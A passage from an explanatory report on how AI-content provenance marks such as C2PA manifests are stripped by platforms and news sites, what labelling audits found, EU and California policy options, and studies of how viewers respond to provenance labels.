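- **File size.** Fstoppers' *Adding Metadata to Your Images Is a Waste of Time* traces the habit partly to a time when saving a couple of kilobytes was crucial. It still matters for small pictures. A 10-kilobyte manifest adds 2% to a 500-kilobyte photograph but doubles the size of a 10-kilobyte thumbnail.
- **Privacy.** Phones often record where they took a picture. A platform that deletes all metadata can't reveal anyone's home address this way, but it also deletes the photographer's name.
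- **Old software.** Many publishing systems are older than C2PA and don't recognise a manifest.

Social media sites were removing metadata from photos long before AI marking. IPTC launched a campaign for embedded metadata in 2011. In IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos*, someone who worked on its tests asked for a "sweet spot" between keeping all metadata and removing all of it.

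A picture can also lose its marks after it leaves the publisher. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company whose servers store copies of pictures close to readers and often compress them again. Cloudflare, which serves about 20% of the web, was the first major network to support Content Credentials, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials*. But site owners have to switch on a setting to preserve the credentials, according to PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025). Many owners probably don't know the setting exists.

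Delivery networks don't seem to be the main reason news photographs lack metadata. IPTC's *CDN analysis* found ordinary photo metadata in 7.4% of the news images that Cloudflare delivered and 4.8% of those from its competitor Fastly. Even among images that came through no identified network, only 12.8% had it. Most of these pictures must have lost their metadata earlier, or never had any.

### What the platform audits found

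In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its manifest contained the words "Created using Generative AI". They posted it on eight social platforms using the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube labelled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

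Eight removals out of eight suggest that stripping was normal, but one clip isn't enough to measure how often each platform labels AI videos. The test also doesn't show what the platforms would have done with a watermark. OpenAI said it had put invisible marks in Sora videos, but at the time only its own staff could use the detector.

Indicator ran a larger audit that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators.

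Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the largest share, 67% each. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October.

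IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains many of the failures. Meta AI put an unsigned IPTC field in its files, while OpenAI and Google put the same information inside a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn read the manifests but ignored the IPTC field, so it missed Meta's pictures. Instagram seems to have read the IPTC field but ignored the manifests. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests. LinkedIn and Pinterest could therefore each read two of the three companies' marks, which would explain why each scored 67% if each company's tools supplied about a third of the items.

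These failures came from products whose makers all claimed to support AI labelling. OpenAI and Google both used the C2PA standard, but in different versions, and some platforms could handle only one. IPTC recommends that generators write both the manifest and the plain field, which would be an easy improvement.

A third test is harder to assess. *Digital Provenance*, a technology review by the consultancy Rubinlake, says that AI Identifiers tested nine major platforms in June 2026 and found that only three took in C2PA-signed files automatically. File-transfer limits, moderation procedures and old publishing systems hindered the others. The review doesn't name the platforms or say how many files the testers used. A platform that accepts a signed file may also not show viewers its provenance, so this second-hand result deserves much less weight than Indicator's counts.

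All these tests took place before the EU's marking duty began, so they can't show whether the duty has changed what platforms do. In August 2026 Adobe Research wrote that many platforms still removed metadata during upload.

Platforms that don't read marks mostly have to rely on users to declare AI-generated media, and someone who posts a fake to deceive people has a reason not to declare it. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video of what sounded like President Trump berating his Cabinet over the Epstein documents. The video had no AI label, and more than three million people watched it within days.

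### News sites lose marks too

News organisations helped to start C2PA, but few pass provenance data on to readers. Since mid-2026 IPTC has run Metawatch, a monthly check for embedded metadata in the main photographs of up to 20 recent articles on each news site. On 1 November it covered 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that 9.9% of the images had any IPTC metadata and 0.54%, or about 40 pictures, had a C2PA manifest. It found no metadata on 377 of the sites.

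Metawatch finds few manifests, and most don't come from press cameras. In the July run, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) counted 15 among 6,845 images. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website.

The share of editorial images that name a copyright holder or give a credit has changed little in eight years. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports 7.7% in September 2026, compared with 8% in a 2018 study by the company IMATAG. The share with no metadata rose from 80% to 89.3%, though the two studies sampled images differently. The Washington Post, whose reporters exposed the platforms, had credit information in 31% of its pictures in 2019 and in none of those in Metawatch's sample.

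Some low scores may be misleading, because a site can send different files to an automated crawler than to a reader. But USA Today's score rose from 0% in 2019 to between 74% and 95% in 2026, which shows that a large publisher can fix the problem. Few are trying, and over Metawatch's first four runs, nine publishers started to include metadata while 18 stopped.

### Where a mark is most likely to fail

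A viewer learns that an item is AI-generated only if several steps all succeed. Suppose generators mark 90% of AI items, 40% of those marks survive upload, platforms label 30% of the items whose marks survive, and half of viewers notice the label. The chance that a viewer who sees an AI item learns about its origin is then

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 5.4%

These figures are invented, but they show how much each step matters.

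| Change | Marked | Mark survives | Labelled | Noticed | Viewers informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 5.4% |
| Generators mark everything | 100% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6% |
| Twice as many marks survive | 90% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 10.8% |
| Platforms label every surviving mark | 90% | 40% | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Both platform changes | 90% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 36% |

Because the rates multiply, doubling any of them doubles the result, but some have more room to improve than others. Marking can rise only from 90% to 100%, so even a perfectly enforced duty on generators would inform few additional viewers, while changes by platforms could inform far more.

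Whether it helps more to mark more items or to preserve more marks depends on how many items are already marked. If generators marked only 30% of items, viewers would learn the origin of 1.8% of all items. Marking everything would raise that to 6%, but doubling the share of marks that survive would raise it only to 3.6%. When Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators before the EU's marking duty, only 19 added machine-readable marks, so it made sense for the EU to start with generators. Once most generators comply, a further rule for platforms would achieve more.

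Generators can also add a watermark, as the EU Code requires, to make provenance information more likely to survive, but a label still appears only if the platform runs the right detector.

For popular tools, real labelling rates may be higher than in the example. The example's first three steps lead to labels on 10.8% of items, whereas Instagram labelled 14% in March and LinkedIn 67%. But Indicator used only mainstream generators and didn't try to hide anything. A forger can choose a generator that adds no marks, or remove the marks before posting. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often platforms label the most harmful fakes, and a platform could greatly increase its labelling rate while missing nearly all of them.

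### Why the EU Code only encourages platforms

The EU Code encourages platforms to keep marks but doesn't require them to, mainly because Article 50 of the AI Act imposes no duties on platforms that only distribute other people's pictures. A voluntary code can't extend the law to them.

Google and Meta signed the Code as AI providers, so they have to mark what their generators make, but the Code doesn't oblige their platforms YouTube and Instagram to show viewers a mark from someone else's generator.

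A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce the serious risks their services create. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, but it does not require platforms to preserve every mark. California will go further in January 2027, when it starts requiring large platforms to show provenance data.

A duty to preserve everything calls for caution because a manifest may name someone who filmed in secret, and a small forum may not be able to afford new software. But to label AI content, a platform only needs to learn from the manifest whether AI made or changed it. A rule could require large platforms to read and display that fact while still letting them delete names and locations. Researchers and journalists would lose the full record, so the platform could offer to preserve it when the person posting agrees.

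### Why each side waits for the other

Kaptur's *The industry finally stopped theorizing and started building the infrastructure* calls provenance a collective action problem, meaning the system fails if photographers, newsrooms or viewers don't do their part. For example, platforms and producers can get stuck waiting for each other.

Suppose displaying marks costs a platform 6 units and would bring it 20 if every upload had a mark. If the benefit is proportional to the share of marked uploads, the platform builds the display only when that share is above 30%. Suppose also that signing costs a newsroom 4 units and would bring it 10 if its whole audience could see the signature. If that benefit is proportional too, the newsroom signs only when more than 40% of its audience can see the signature. When 5% of uploads have marks and 10% of the audience can see them, the platform doesn't build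 the display and the newsroom doesn't sign, though both would continue if they were already doing so and both figures were 90%.

One large participant can help start adoption. Pennington (2025) reports that the BBC was particularly interested in publishing on LinkedIn because the site supported C2PA. A law that applies to only one side can also start it. In the example, a rule that raised marked uploads above 30% would make the display worth building, and the newsrooms could then follow.

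The EU's marking duty may make labels common on AI output, but it doesn't cover real photographs, so camera records could remain rare. Only 0.54% of the news images that Metawatch sampled had manifests, so a platform that built a display for signed photojournalism would have almost nothing to show.

In Indicator's first audit, Google and Meta often failed to label pictures from their own generators on their own platforms. Each company controlled both the mark and the display, so waiting for others can't explain these failures. It seems more likely that they gave the work a low priority, as Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, told Indicator. If a platform expects to gain little from labels however many files carry marks, more marking won't persuade it to add them, and a direct duty to label might be the only thing that does.

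### What viewers make of provenance displays

News publishers may have more to gain. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed previews of news articles to 6,114 adults in Norway, Britain and the United States in late 2024. Some previews had no provenance label. Others had a Content Credentials logo alone, a label with the picture's source, date and place, or a full panel that also described checks and edits.

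Compared with no label, the logo raised trust in the news source by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, the source details by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. The full panel's effect is about half the gap in trust between well-trusted outlets, such as the BBC, and less trusted ones, such as The Sun. The logo alone made no difference in the United States. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the labels than trusted ones did.

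This is good news for publishers, but the experiment couldn't test whether labels help readers spot fakes, because all the images were real. The researchers made up some details where the real records had gaps, and used placeholder text for the edits. Trust rose even though readers had no way to check any of it. A dishonest outlet could presumably get the same benefit from an impressive-looking panel, unless the browser or platform verified the signature and controlled the display.

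The BBC's own study, cited by Trattner and colleagues, was even more positive. Labels increased trust among 83% of participants, and 96% found them useful. According to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, the project began with 12 to 15 people and then surveyed 200. It involved a single news brand, so the larger experiment is better evidence.

Labels can also do harm, especially when a record is damaged. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, asked 595 people in Britain and the United States to rate posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with it. About half of them saw some records marked as incomplete or invalid. The table shows how trust changed in this group, on a five-point scale.

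| State of the record | Picture supports the claim about it | Picture doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Provenance helped when it revealed a deception. People's belief in claims about composite pictures, assembled from several sources, fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. But an invalid record reduced trust in honest media more than in misleading media. Participants confused the validity of the record with the truth of the picture.

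The study assigned each state to particular posts, so the result for honest media with an incomplete record comes from a single news article. The comparison is still fairly convincing, because other participants saw the same article with a normal record. The change in trust in the article was 0.48 points worse when the record appeared incomplete. Two of the researchers worked at Adobe and one at the BBC, which both helped found C2PA, so they had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

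If a publisher's site keeps a picture's manifest but recompresses the picture without adding a new signature, a checking tool reports the record as invalid. Metawatch found one such picture among its 15 manifests in July. Feng and colleagues' evidence suggests that readers who saw that warning might trust an honest photograph less than if the site had deleted the manifest. A display could reduce the harm by explaining that the file has changed since signing, which is common and doesn't make the picture false.

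The wording and design of a label may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Feng and colleagues tested an icon alone and with one or two pieces of text, along with four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History". They found no significant differences, although participants asked for clearer terms and something they could take in at a glance. In the EU's icon tests, adding a word such as "modified" helped. The results could both be right, because the EU measured whether people understood the icon, while Feng and colleagues mainly measured whether people believed the picture. People scrolling through a real feed would also probably notice fewer labels than test participants, who have been told to pay attention.

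Neither of the two large experiments tested an honest picture with no mark in a feed where most other pictures have one. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that because signed metadata is easy to remove, checkers who want to deter removal would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious. That would also cast suspicion on every honest photograph whose metadata a platform has removed. Feng and colleagues found a hint that people judge a picture partly by the marks on other pictures in the feed. Posts with a normal record gained an extra 0.08 points of trust when other posts had incomplete or invalid records.
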